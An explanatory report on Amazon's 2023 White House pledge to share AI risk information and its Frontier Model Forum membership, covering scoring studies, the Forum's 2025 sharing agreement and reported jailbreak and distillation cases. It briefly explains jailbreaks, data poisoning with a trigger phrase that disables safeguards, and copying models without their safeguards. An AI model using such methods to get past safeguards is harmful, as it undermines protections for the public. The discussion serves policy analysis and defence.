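# Amazon's 2023 pledge to share AI risk information and its membership of the Frontier Model Forum

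## What did Amazon promise in July 2023?

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced that seven companies developing artificial intelligence (AI) had made eight voluntary promises to the US government (the White House commitments). The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the second promise, the information-sharing commitment, they agreed to work toward sharing information about AI risks with each other and with governments. The other seven cover testing models for dangers, guarding them against theft, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated images and sound, publishing what models can and cannot do, studying harms to society, and applying AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Amazon builds its own AI models and also sells access to other developers' models through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS).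 In May 2024 it joined the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded in July 2023.

The White House attached no penalties to the commitments. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), described the wording as often broad and noted the lack of any enforcement mechanism, but still considered the commitments the administration's most serious step so far toward regulating AI. O'Brien and Miller (2023) of the Associated Press observed in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that some of the promises called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

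### The wording of the information-sharing commitment

The White House published two versions of the promise on the same day. In the fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies "commit to sharing information" with one another and with governments, academics and civil society groups. In the full text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agree only to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments". This is weaker, because a company could work toward sharing in good faith for years without ever sharing anything. Amazon should be held to the full text, since the fact sheet summarizes it and Amazon used the full text's wording in its own announcement.

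The heading of the commitment lists three kinds of information, none of which the White House defined. "Trust and safety risks" is the broadest. Internet companies use the phrase for abuse of their services, such as fraudsters using an AI voice tool to impersonate people's relatives. "Dangerous or emergent capabilities" are abilities that could cause serious harm, or that appear in a model without its developers intending them. If tests showed that a new model could find and exploit unknown flaws in banking software, that result would belong here.

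The last kind is "attempts to circumvent safeguards". A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse questions about making nerve agents. A jailbreak is a way around a safeguard, such as hiding the same question inside a request for a short story. A company that caught users sharing a jailbreak could warn its competitors, whose models may well have the same weakness.

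The single paragraph below the heading contains only one unqualified duty: the companies "commit to establish or join a forum or mechanism". The forum's purpose is to let companies develop and adopt "shared standards and best practices for frontier AI safety", such as the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to handling AI risks from the US standards agency NIST. In the next sentence, the forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information about risks. Because the wording is "can" rather than "will" or "must", it doesn't oblige any company to hand anything over. The companies also "will engage closely" with governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate", and the companies themselves judge what is appropriate.

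When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House reissued the text and softened this part further. *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) allows the forum to facilitate sharing only in ways consistent with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". Under that wording, a confidentiality clause in a customer's contract would be a legitimate reason to withhold information.

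### What an outsider can check

Anyone can check whether Amazon joined a body, because membership lists and press releases are public. It is nearly impossible to disprove that Amazon "worked toward" sharing, and whether it engaged governments "as appropriate" depends on a standard that nobody wrote down. Outsiders would also struggle to confirm actual sharing, since much of it would happen privately to avoid spreading working jailbreaks. Amazon could therefore meet the only firm duty on the day it joined a body, even if no information was ever shared.

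*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to score the promise. It assessed sixteen signatories, including Apple, which signed in July 2024, on thirty yes-or-no questions, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Four of the questions concerned information sharing, and their criteria were stricter than the White House's. Information given to companies or governments had to go beyond what was already public, and a forum for sharing risks had to restrict who could join and what members did with the information. Amazon received three of the four points.

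| Question | Amazon's score | Ground for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company share information with other companies? | Yes | Membership of the Frontier Model Forum |
| Does it share information with government? | No | No relevant evidence |
| Has it established or joined a forum or mechanism? | Yes | Membership of the AI Safety Institute Consortium |
| Does its forum share information on risks? | Yes | The Frontier Model Forum's role in sharing information |

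All three points are based on membership. Wang and colleagues did not identify any specific information that Amazon had shared, and could hardly have done so from public documents alone. All sixteen companies earned the point for joining a forum because they all belonged to the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies and other organisations that NIST convened in 2024 to work on AI safety measurement. Yet the researchers found no evidence that companies gave the government non-public information through the Consortium. The commitment is a poor test of any company because all of them could meet it by joining the same group.

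Amazon may have shared information with the government even though it did not earn the point. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned it, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly. Only the sixth of the eight commitments, on reporting what models can and cannot do, requires publication, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may not be allowed to disclose what it has shared with a government.

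### Did the promise cover Amazon's own models?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or beyond the most capable level of its time. The privacy association IAPP reported that the founders of the Frontier Model Forum used a slightly narrower definition, counting only models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Similarly, where the July commitments "mention particular models", they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's examples of models already released were OpenAI's GPT-4 and its image generator DALL-E 2, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, and Amazon's own Titan family, so Titan was outside this scope from the start.

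Whether the pledge covered a later Amazon model depends on what "current" means. The list of 2023 products supports reading it as the frontier at the date of signing, so that any model more powerful than GPT-4 and its contemporaries would count. If the frontier moves with the industry, a new model counts only if it surpasses everything else on the market, and Amazon has probably never released one that did. *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that Peter DeSantis, the executive in charge of Amazon's AI models and chips, conceded to CNBC in June 2026 that the models had not been "at the very frontier" for the biggest and hardest jobs. He hoped that Amazon would be among the leaders within a year. His concession was about the heaviest workloads, so he did not say that Amazon's models trail at everything.

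Whether the 2023 promise covers Ergo, the model that Amazon (2026) introduced on 1 December 2026, depends on whether the "frontier" is fixed or moves. Amazon calls Ergo a "frontier open-weights model", meaning that anyone can download its numerical parameters. On Amazon's private set of software engineering tasks, Ergo scored 65.4, ahead of two closed models from the previous generation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (55.3) and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 (40.8). The current generation did much better, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 80.8 and Opus 5.5 scoring 85.3. Ergo narrowly beat both of these newer models on DeepSWE, a public coding test, but on a public test of scientific work it scored 21.3, against 67.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 61.2 for Opus 5.5. A model that beats GPT-5.5 is well beyond anything on the White House's 2023 list, so Ergo is in scope if the frontier is fixed at that list but not if it moves as newer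 models are released.

The September version compared new models with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment" instead of with the industry frontier. Under this wording, any Amazon model better than its existing best would count, even if it was far behind rivals' models. But the wording was introduced when the second group of companies signed, and neither document makes clear whether the first seven adopted it.

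The strength of Amazon's models may not matter at all for the information-sharing commitment. The scope clause applies only where a commitment mentions particular models, and this one mentions none. It also lacks the express limit to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope" that five of the other seven commitments carry. On this reading, Amazon had a duty to establish or join a forum whatever the quality of its models. It would have had information to share there, since jailbreaks work even on middling models. Amazon also handles other developers' leading models, whether or not it builds its own, because its Bedrock service gives cloud customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral.

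This seems the better reading, although it has a weakness. The forum's stated purpose is "frontier AI safety", and it can, among other things, help members share news of "advances in frontier capabilities". A company with no frontier models would have little to share about such advances. That might excuse Amazon from reporting on the abilities of its weaker models, but it would hardly excuse the company from taking part in the forum.

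### Duration and monitoring

The commitments have no end date, but the companies "intend" them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House did not specify which country's regulations would count, or who would decide whether they covered the same issues. This omission matters for a company that operates worldwide, because the European Union's AI Act already imposes mandatory requirements on AI developers.

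Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, three months after the companies made their commitments, and the Trump administration later rescinded it. The rescission did not undo the commitments, as Wang and colleagues point out, because the companies had made them independently of the order.

The White House created no mechanism to monitor what the companies did or to inform the public about it. Wang and colleagues regard this as a key design flaw, and suggest that companies making such promises should publish a report within six months on what they have done about each one. Without such reports, outsiders asked the companies directly. For the first anniversary, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä questioned the original seven for *MIT Technology Review*. Six replied, including Amazon, and according to Wang and colleagues, the answers contained less evidence of progress on information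 sharing than on testing and watermarking. In December 2024, researchers preparing a publication for the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, emailed Amazon's press office to ask for a statement on its progress. An Amazon communications manager promised responses by Tuesday of the following week. The commitments did not require Amazon to answer the researchers, or specify what a good answer would contain.

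### Amazon's own account of the promise

Amazon published a statement on the day of the announcement. It reproduced the headings of the eight commitments almost word for word but left out the paragraphs beneath them, so it included the promise to work toward information sharing but not the duty to establish or join a forum. Amazon also described the commitments as concerning "future generative AI models" more powerful than any then released. The White House text applied that limit only to commitments that mention particular models, whereas Amazon's description would extend it to all eight, including information sharing.

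Amazon's wording about the commitments varied during 2023. On the day they were announced, Amazon said it "welcomes" and "supports" them, though it ended the statement by looking forward to delivering on "our shared commitments". A week later, Amazon wrote that it had "signed" them and that AWS was "eager to share knowledge with policymakers, academics, and civil society", a list that does not include the other AI companies. Later in 2023, in a post about the new AI Safety Institute and its consortium, Amazon said it had "endorsed" the commitments and praised them as based on flexible best practices that could evolve along with AI.

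About a year after the signing, Amazon credited frameworks like the White House commitments with helping companies, governments and researchers work together. David Zapolsky, speaking for the company, also called information sharing among companies and governments a key to responsible AI, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Calls for Development of Global Rules for Responsible AI*. He gave the AI Safety Institute Consortium as an example. Wang and colleagues found no sign that companies had given the government any non-public information through the consortium.

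## Did joining the Frontier Model Forum keep the promise?

Amazon met the one firm duty in the information-sharing commitment, to establish or join a forum or mechanism, by joining the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024. It had arguably met that duty in February by joining the AI Safety Institute Consortium. Membership is much weaker evidence that Amazon shared anything, because the Forum's published membership rules do not require companies to share information about risks, and Amazon has cited its membership several times without describing any particular information it shared.

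### What the Forum asks of its members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after they and Amazon made the White House commitments. The joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, repeats language from the commitments. One aim was to share knowledge about "trust and safety risks", a phrase from the heading of the information-sharing commitment. Another was to support uses of AI against climate change, cancer and cyber threats, which are the examples in the eighth commitment. The founders also planned "trusted, secure mechanisms" for companies and governments to share information about AI risks. They intended to follow responsible disclosure, the cybersecurity practice of reporting a flaw privately to whoever can fix it before making it public.

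The research organisation GovAI thought the launch lent weight to the commitments. Its paper *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* also suggested that the White House's endorsement of sharing might ease an older worry that antitrust law would limit how far competitors could cooperate on safety.

On a strict reading of the founders' conditions, Amazon would have had trouble joining in 2023. Members had to "develop and deploy" frontier models, and the founders counted only models that exceeded the most advanced existing ones. Amazon wrote in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its submission to the UK government's AI safety summit, that its Titan models posed no added safety risk compared with a baseline such as internet access alone.

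The Frontier Model Forum had loosened its membership requirements by the time Amazon joined. Companies then had to show that they were either building toward frontier models or deploying them, and that they had a record of building safety measures into their development process. The deployment option suits Amazon, which deploys other developers' leading models through its Bedrock service. The Forum did not say in its announcement which of the two options Amazon had met.

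The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists the conditions in more detail. A member must have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. Its safety reviews must be able to delay or suspend a release, and it must support safety research, including third-party evaluations. It must also take part in the Forum's workshops and activities and help fund its safety work for at least three years. For Amazon, three years counted from the announcement would end in May 2027.

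None of these conditions requires a member to tell the others about a jailbreak or a worrying test result, so a company could attend every workshop and pay its share without disclosing such findings.

Still, the Forum has more to do with sharing than its entry conditions suggest. *FMF Information Sharing* describes the Forum's mandate as establishing a trusted and secure mechanism for sharing information between industry, civil society and government. When Amazon joined, the Forum called information sharing "central to the FMF's mission and operations" and reported that members already shared lessons learned. But the formal channel was still unfinished. Members did not sign their agreement on sharing vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern until March 2025, ten months after Amazon joined.

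### What Amazon said on joining

The White House set no deadline for joining a forum, so Amazon did not break the promise by waiting ten months. It was already working with other bodies, and a week after the pledge it named four: NIST, the international standards organisation ISO, the Responsible AI Institute, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit through which companies and civil society groups develop responsible practices.

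Amazon was most explicit about sharing before it joined the Forum. In its October 2023 submission to the British summit, it wrote that it intended to take part in "cross-industry information sharing programs" to exchange threat intelligence about potential frontier safety risks. Threat intelligence is information about who is attacking a system and how, which is close to the "attempts to circumvent safeguards" in the White House text. However, Amazon stated only an intention and did not name a programme.

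On 20 May 2024 the Frontier Model Forum announced that Amazon and Meta were joining. David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel and head of global public policy, said in the announcement that Amazon would work with industry partners to advance "the science, standards, and best practices" of AI safety and security. He did not mention the White House or information sharing. Nick Clegg, speaking for Meta, referred to "identifying and sharing best practices" but did not mention the White House either.

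Best practices differ from risk information. A company that explains how it tests whether its models help with biological weapons is sharing a best practice, while a warning that one of its models gave such help would be risk information. Zapolsky's statement is consistent with the duty to join a forum, but it doesn't support the idea that Amazon joined to exchange warnings.

### Where Amazon has cited its membership

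In its post marking a year since the pledge, Amazon claimed significant progress on "public-private information sharing" but did not name the Forum, which it had joined only weeks earlier. Its example was the AI Safety Institute Consortium, an odd choice because the Consortium's work, as Amazon described it, doesn't require anyone to disclose a risk already found. That work consists of measurement research, safety evaluations and guidelines, including guidelines on detecting AI-generated content, which may help companies find risks. In a separate post about the Consortium, Amazon pledged $5 million in computing credits for tools to evaluate models, and noted that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the arrangement.

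Amazon's cloud business gave a fuller account at its New York summit on 10 July 2024. Amazon's *A progress update on our commitment to safe, responsible generative AI* (2024), by Vasi Philomin, the AWS vice-president for generative AI, does not mention the White House, but several of its headings closely follow the commitments, including those on watermarking and on society's greatest challenges. One is "Promoted collaboration among companies and governments regarding trust and safety risks". The corresponding White House heading uses "information sharing" instead of "collaboration".

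Under this heading, Philomin listed the Consortium and an accord against deceptive AI content in elections. He then wrote that Amazon kept finding new ways to encourage information sharing among companies and governments. His examples were membership of the Forum and work with the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human to prevent the use of Amazon's AI for child exploitation. Listing the membership under this heading suggests that Amazon regarded it as part of keeping the promise. But Philomin gave the Forum only one sentence, which described its purpose in the same terms Zapolsky had used, as science, standards and best practices.

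Amazon and the other companies gave *MIT Technology Review* brief replies that summer, according to Wang and colleagues. Around the same time, Shannon Kellogg, an Amazon vice-president for public policy, told a Washington audience that the commitments had served as "a foundation" for work with policymakers and governments, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. In the same article, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman judged that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, often weakly. His main example was the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws, which he thought a company could arguably keep even if its scheme excluded many problems with its models. The same reasoning applies to a promise that a company can keep by joining a forum.

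The most concrete example came in November 2024, when the regulatory news service MLex asked the original signatories for updates. *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (Miller, 2024) reports that Amazon said it had recently helped to host two workshops. One covered threat models for AI and biological risk, meaning accounts of who might misuse a model and by what steps, and the other covered best practices for third-party evaluations, to assist the government AI safety institutes. The article lists the workshops under information sharing, just after describing the Forum, but does not say whether the Forum organised them. Amazon's reported description also does not show whether companies exchanged sensitive findings at the workshops or discussed only general methods.

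The Brennan Center's inquiry gave Amazon its clearest opportunity to explain how it had kept the promise. The researchers asked each company to reply by 16 January 2025, describing its efforts on each numbered commitment in turn. Schrantz (2025) replied for Amazon on 28 January but did not follow the numbering. She described Amazon's safety work since the pledge as "in line with those commitments", and named red-teaming (attacking its own models to find flaws), partnerships with industry and the marking of AI-generated content. She listed the Forum among the partnerships and described it as dedicated to science, standards and best practices.

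Schrantz used the phrase "information sharing" only once, in describing an AI initiative of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that Amazon had taken part in. The initiative's work included identifying ways to improve information sharing between government and the private sector. She did not mention the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which Amazon had made its main example of information sharing six months earlier.

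Google's reply to the same request shows what a numbered answer makes possible. Google copied out each commitment and listed its work beneath it. Under information sharing it gave five items:

- tools and resources for a US pilot programme that widens access to AI research
- the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024
- guidance from the Partnership on AI on releasing models safely
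- a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons
- a public competition to find harmful failures in image generators

Google had co-founded the Forum but did not list it here. It mentioned the Forum under the first commitment, on testing, because the founders had helped set up a $10 million fund for safety research. None of the five items Google did list here is a private warning about a risk. That gap is easy to see in Google's answer, whereas Amazon did not specify which partnerships were supposed to satisfy which promise.

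Amazon has described the Forum as a channel for risk information, but only when writing about other pledges. In its Frontier Model Safety Framework, written to follow up the Seoul commitments, Amazon said it "will utilize" industry bodies, including the Forum, to tell other developers about the threats it sees and, "where appropriate", how it has responded to them. The sharing was meant to help developers collectively defend against adversaries trying to undermine the security of frontier models. This is close to what the White House had asked for in 2023, but the statement is in the future tense and lets Amazon decide when sharing its responses is appropriate.

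The framework also presents the Forum and similar bodies as an opportunity to "share findings related to our models". Amazon reused this passage in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which it wrote for a voluntary G7 scheme under which AI companies answer a standard set of questions on the OECD's website. The report again lists the Forum under information sharing, but shortens the phrase to "share findings". The omission of "related to our models" may be an accident of editing, but only Amazon could supply findings about its own models.

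The Hiroshima questionnaire has a question about how a company shares information on vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse. Amazon answered that it used "reporting and notification mechanisms and cross-industry collaboration" and balanced transparency against security. It gave no example of an AI risk that it had reported to another developer. It also answered "yes" when asked whether it used incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks. This suggests that Amazon receives outside information, but does not show that any of it came through the Forum.

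| Statement by Amazon | Pledge under discussion | Names the Forum? | Links the Forum to information sharing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zapolsky on joining, May 2024 | None | Yes | No |
| One-year post, 2024 | White House commitments | No | No |
| AWS progress update, July 2024 | None named | Yes | By placement only |
| Email to the Brennan Center, January 2025 | White House commitments | Yes | No |
| Frontier Model Safety Framework | Seoul commitments | Yes | Yes |
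| Hiroshima report, October 2025 | G7 Hiroshima process | Yes | Yes |

In these six statements, Amazon never said that it had kept the White House's information-sharing commitment by joining the Forum. The commitment did not require Amazon to say so, but without such a statement, outsiders have had to infer the connection, mostly from Philomin's single sentence.

### What the scores measure

Wang and colleagues drew that connection when they scored the companies. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, citing a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team ignored leaks and press reports so that each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. Amazon earned 20 of the 30 points (66.7%), the same as Meta and above the average of 53%. OpenAI scored highest,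 with 83.3%, and Apple lowest, with 13.3%.

On information sharing, every company earned the point for joining a forum, but only two earned the point for sharing with government. Nine earned the point for sharing with other companies, although Scale AI does not receive it in the study's detailed notes, which would make the total eight. Seven earned the point for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. These were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum and Stability AI, which qualified through commitments on sharing information about child sexual abuse material.

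Two of Amazon's three points on this commitment depend on the Forum, and the evidence for both is Philomin's post. Without those two points, Amazon's score for information sharing would fall from 75% to 25%, the same as Adobe's, Apple's and Palantir's. Its overall score would fall to 60%.

One could object that these two points reward membership instead of sharing. The researchers did not treat membership of the AI Safety Institute Consortium as evidence of sharing. The difference is partly defensible, because the Forum restricts who can join and describes sharing as central to its work. Wang and colleagues also explain that, because the White House had not defined what would be enough, they credited constructive steps that met a minimum standard of public accountability. That is a reasonable rule for scoring vague promises, but a point awarded under it cannot establish that Amazon shared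 anything.

A second objection, that the companies never promised to publish what they shared, favours Amazon. Wang and colleagues reply that it is still fair to judge companies on their disclosures, because they made the commitments publicly and have spoken in favour of transparency. They add that companies could probably reveal more without harming their finances, reputation or security. Amazon could, for example, publish the number of warnings it had sent to other Forum members without describing any jailbreaks. Their reply justifies withholding a point when there is no evidence, but Amazon's silence does not show that it shared nothing.

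Wang and colleagues also found that the six Forum members were the six highest scorers, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other companies. The two points that come with membership are worth 6.7 percentage points, so they explain at most a fifth of the gap. Early signing does not seem to explain the rest by itself, because Inflection, the only July 2023 signatory outside the Forum, scored 36.7%. The Forum's admission rules probably matter more, because the Forum admits companies that already publish safety guidelines and support outside evaluations, and similar practices earn points elsewhere in the study's thirty questions. Amazon's high overall score is therefore poor evidence that joining the Forum changed its behaviour.

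## What has been shared inside the Forum?

The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members have exchanged information about weaknesses in AI models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities, the three subjects of an agreement the members signed in March 2025. The Forum lists Amazon among the companies taking part but has never disclosed what Amazon sent or received. The few public accounts that name companies concern Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

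### The 2025 sharing agreement

The Frontier Model Forum announced the agreement on 28 March 2025, about twenty months after the White House pledge and ten months after Amazon joined the Forum. All the members, including Amazon, signed it. According to the announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the previous year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to define what they could share and what legal protection they needed. Wang and colleagues scored Amazon's membership on evidence from before this agreement.

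The agreement is voluntary. It lets companies share information but does not oblige them to, and the Forum has not published the text. It covers three categories:

| Category | What it covers | The Forum's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that could compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, data poisoning |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulate them | Potential threat actors, attack vectors, cyber-threat indicators |
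| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyberattacks; model autonomy |

Adversarial inputs are crafted to make a model make a mistake, such as a photograph altered slightly so that the model misreads it. Data poisoning means planting corrupted examples in the data a model learns from, for example so that a secret phrase later switches off its safeguards. An attack vector is a way into a system, such as a stolen password, and a cyber-threat indicator is a trace of an attacker, such as an internet address. Model autonomy is a model's ability to pursue tasks without human direction.

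Two of these categories closely match the White House's wording. Vulnerabilities include "attempts to circumvent safeguards", and capabilities of concern resemble "dangerous or emergent capabilities". But the White House also listed "trust and safety risks", which is much broader than anything in the agreement. The Forum says its sharing is narrowly scoped to national security and public safety risks, so it would probably exclude a warning about fraudsters using an AI voice tool. A company could therefore share everything the agreement covers and still address only part of the White House's list.

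### Why competitors needed an agreement

Antitrust law limits what competitors may coordinate, and exchanging sensitive business information can attract legal scrutiny. A safety warning may contain such information. If Amazon told Google that an unreleased model could break into corporate networks without human help, it would also reveal how good its next product was. The warning might also expose trade secrets, such as how Amazon had trained the model. Sharing a working jailbreak carries another risk, because anyone could use it if it leaked.

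The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, argues that information sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. To address this, the Forum developed what it calls "legal and technical architecture" to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It has not publicly explained how the technical part works.

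The Forum has been more open about how companies may use what they receive. It lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. They include testing models, improving safeguards, detecting misuse, preparing for incidents, and generating artificial training examples to correct a known safety gap. If Anthropic sent Amazon a set of jailbreaks, Amazon could test them on its own models and train those models to resist the ones that worked. The list does not include advertising that Anthropic's model had more weaknesses than Amazon's. These limits should make companies more willing to share, although the Forum has not described any penalty for breaking them.

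### What the Forum has reported

Before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum held preliminary briefings on lessons from its members' publications, including OpenAI's threat reports and several jailbreaks that Anthropic had published. It also helped notify researchers at other member companies. Amazon's researchers may have been among them, but the Forum did not name the recipients. Because the briefings drew on published work, they are weak evidence of a channel for confidential warnings.

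The Forum first reported on the agreement on 16 February 2026, in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It announced that members had "successfully shared" the information the agreement covers, which means all three categories. The material ranged from security vulnerabilities and "jailbreak repositories" to improved safety protocols. A collection of jailbreaks is more useful than a single warning because a company can test all of them on its own model to see which work.

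The Forum also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a question about growing a virus in a laboratory might come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. The resources include documents on emerging practices for how models should respond, and datasets for evaluating them. These resources are the most concrete product of the sharing that the Forum has described. The Forum planned to release more details later in 2026.

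In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum called the first year's results "promising" and reported that the sharing had led to concrete improvements in safety and security across member companies. It named Amazon as one of the six companies among which it had "piloted" the sharing, which is the closest it has come to saying that Amazon took part. However, a company can belong to a pilot and only receive information, and the Forum did not say which companies had made improvements.

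Neither document gives the number of items shared, the dates, or the companies that sent and received them, and neither identifies a flaw that a company fixed because of a warning. The Forum's statements therefore don't show whether Amazon sent any warnings.

The Forum has not cited any independent check of these results either. Its members fund it, and it is registered under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers trade associations and similar business groups. It has an interest in showing that the agreement works, and its claims are too general for an outsider to test. That is no reason to think its account is false, and it would be surprising if six companies had built this system and never used it.

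### The sharing on copied models

The press has reported one case in more detail. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (6 April 2026) reports that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter.

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually more powerful, model. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. It becomes adversarial when an outsider collects answers on a large scale in breach of the developer's terms of service. The copy can gain many of the original's abilities without its safeguards, so the practice threatens public safety as well as the developer's revenue.

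Bloomberg attributed the sharing to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so its report is not evidence that Amazon took part. Amazon might have had something to contribute, because someone could try to copy Anthropic's models through Amazon's Bedrock service. It is unclear whether the three companies used the 2025 agreement. Distillation could count as a threat under that agreement's terms if the copier gained unauthorised access to a model.

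The sharing seems to have been limited. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified at a congressional hearing on 4 June 2026 that antitrust law had forced the Forum to be "fairly conservative" even in discussing how to identify distillation, and that it had not discussed how to counter it (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). This is consistent with Bloomberg's report, which concerned detection. Countering distillation might require competitors to agree on which customers to cut off, and such an agreement could look like a boycott.

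Meserole's evidence also shows that the 2025 agreement did not remove the antitrust problem. About fourteen months after the Forum's members signed it, including the three companies in Bloomberg's report, the Forum still thought some conversations about a recognised security threat were too risky.

### Could the Forum publish more?

There are good reasons to keep the details secret. Publication could spread working jailbreaks and help attackers choose a target by revealing which company had reported a weakness. It might also embarrass companies that report problems and discourage them from doing so again. With only six members, even a monthly count could suggest which company had reported a problem if one of them was known to have had a security incident that month.

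These reasons are much less persuasive against publishing annual totals. The Forum could publish how many items were shared in each category and how many members had shared at least one. If all six members had, the public would know that Amazon had contributed, without learning what it had shared. If only four had, outsiders could not tell whether Amazon was one of them, but they would know that signing the agreement did not always lead to sharing.

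Totals could mislead, since a company might send many trivial jailbreaks to look cooperative. In his written statement for the June hearing, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) advised that channels prioritise meaningful and actionable information over volume. Totals would be more informative if they showed how serious the items were.

The Forum has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks that might help. Ferreira (2026) reported in November, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, that the scale grades a jailbreak by the capabilities it unlocks, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. Ferreira compared it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. Anthropic had also drafted a severity scale, with partners in Glasswing, its cyberdefence project. The Forum is accepting public comments on its framework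 until 21 December 2026 and is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings with it. If they do, the Forum could count the serious jailbreaks its members had shared and publish the number without describing any of them.

### Where governments come in

The White House commitment covered sharing with governments as well as among companies, but the 2025 agreement restricts sharing to Forum members. In February 2026 the Forum listed its future priorities, which included building channels that involve governments "as needed". Three months later it was still planning to "explore appropriate information sharing with government partners".

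In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, which helps to explain why its channel is separate from what companies must tell regulators. Suppose a developer discovers a jailbreak that makes its model write working malware. Warning other developers would be information sharing, which is usually voluntary and continuous. If a criminal then used the jailbreak in an attack and the law required the developer to notify an authority, that notice would be incident reporting. Blocking the criminal's account and repairing the safeguard would be incident response.

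The Forum's agreement covers sharing among its members. In slides of the same title for a NIST workshop two days later, the Forum said it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". It also recommended that sharing arrangements not inadvertently trigger a duty to report, because companies would then limit what they told each other. This is a reasonable concern, especially for near misses and early warning signs that no law requires a company to report. The drawback is that one company can warn five competitors about a weakness without any government hearing of it.

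Governments may receive such warnings in other ways. Meserole testified that many frontier developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. He did not name the developers. He urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones. He also asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they volunteer to an agency could become public.

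His testimony suggests that the existing channels had not kept policymakers well informed. He argued that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed a long-standing trend, but that policymakers' awareness of it had been "relatively low". In the transcript published by Hendrix, he added that this was the third time in three or four years that AI had surprised policymakers but not experts. Secrecy cannot fully explain this, because much of his evidence for the trend came from published tests and research. But one purpose of the 2023 promise was to warn governments about emerging capabilities, and the Forum's director thought they needed better warning.

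### Membership and expansion by late 2026

Meserole listed Amazon as one of the Forum's six members in June 2026 and testified that all six were party to the sharing agreement. He called it a "side agreement", which suggests the companies signed it in addition to their ordinary membership terms.

In February, the Frontier Model Forum announced plans to pilot sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier AI developers. It was still working on this in May. The updates on its information-sharing page, which run up to the May brief, do not name any outside company that has joined.

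In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that these three Forum members hoped to launch a separate safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. The body would not extend the 2025 agreement to new companies, and Amazon was not reported to be leading it.

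## What has Amazon told governments and other developers directly?

Amazon's best-documented warning about an AI risk concerned another company's model. In June 2026 its researchers found a way past a cybersecurity safeguard on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Amazon reportedly notified Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the flaw with the White House and the Treasury on 11 June. The government imposed export controls the next day, and Anthropic took the model offline worldwide. In 2025 Amazon also sent the US clearing house for child abuse material more than a million reports about its AI training data, but the clearing house could not act on them.

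### The warning about Fable 5

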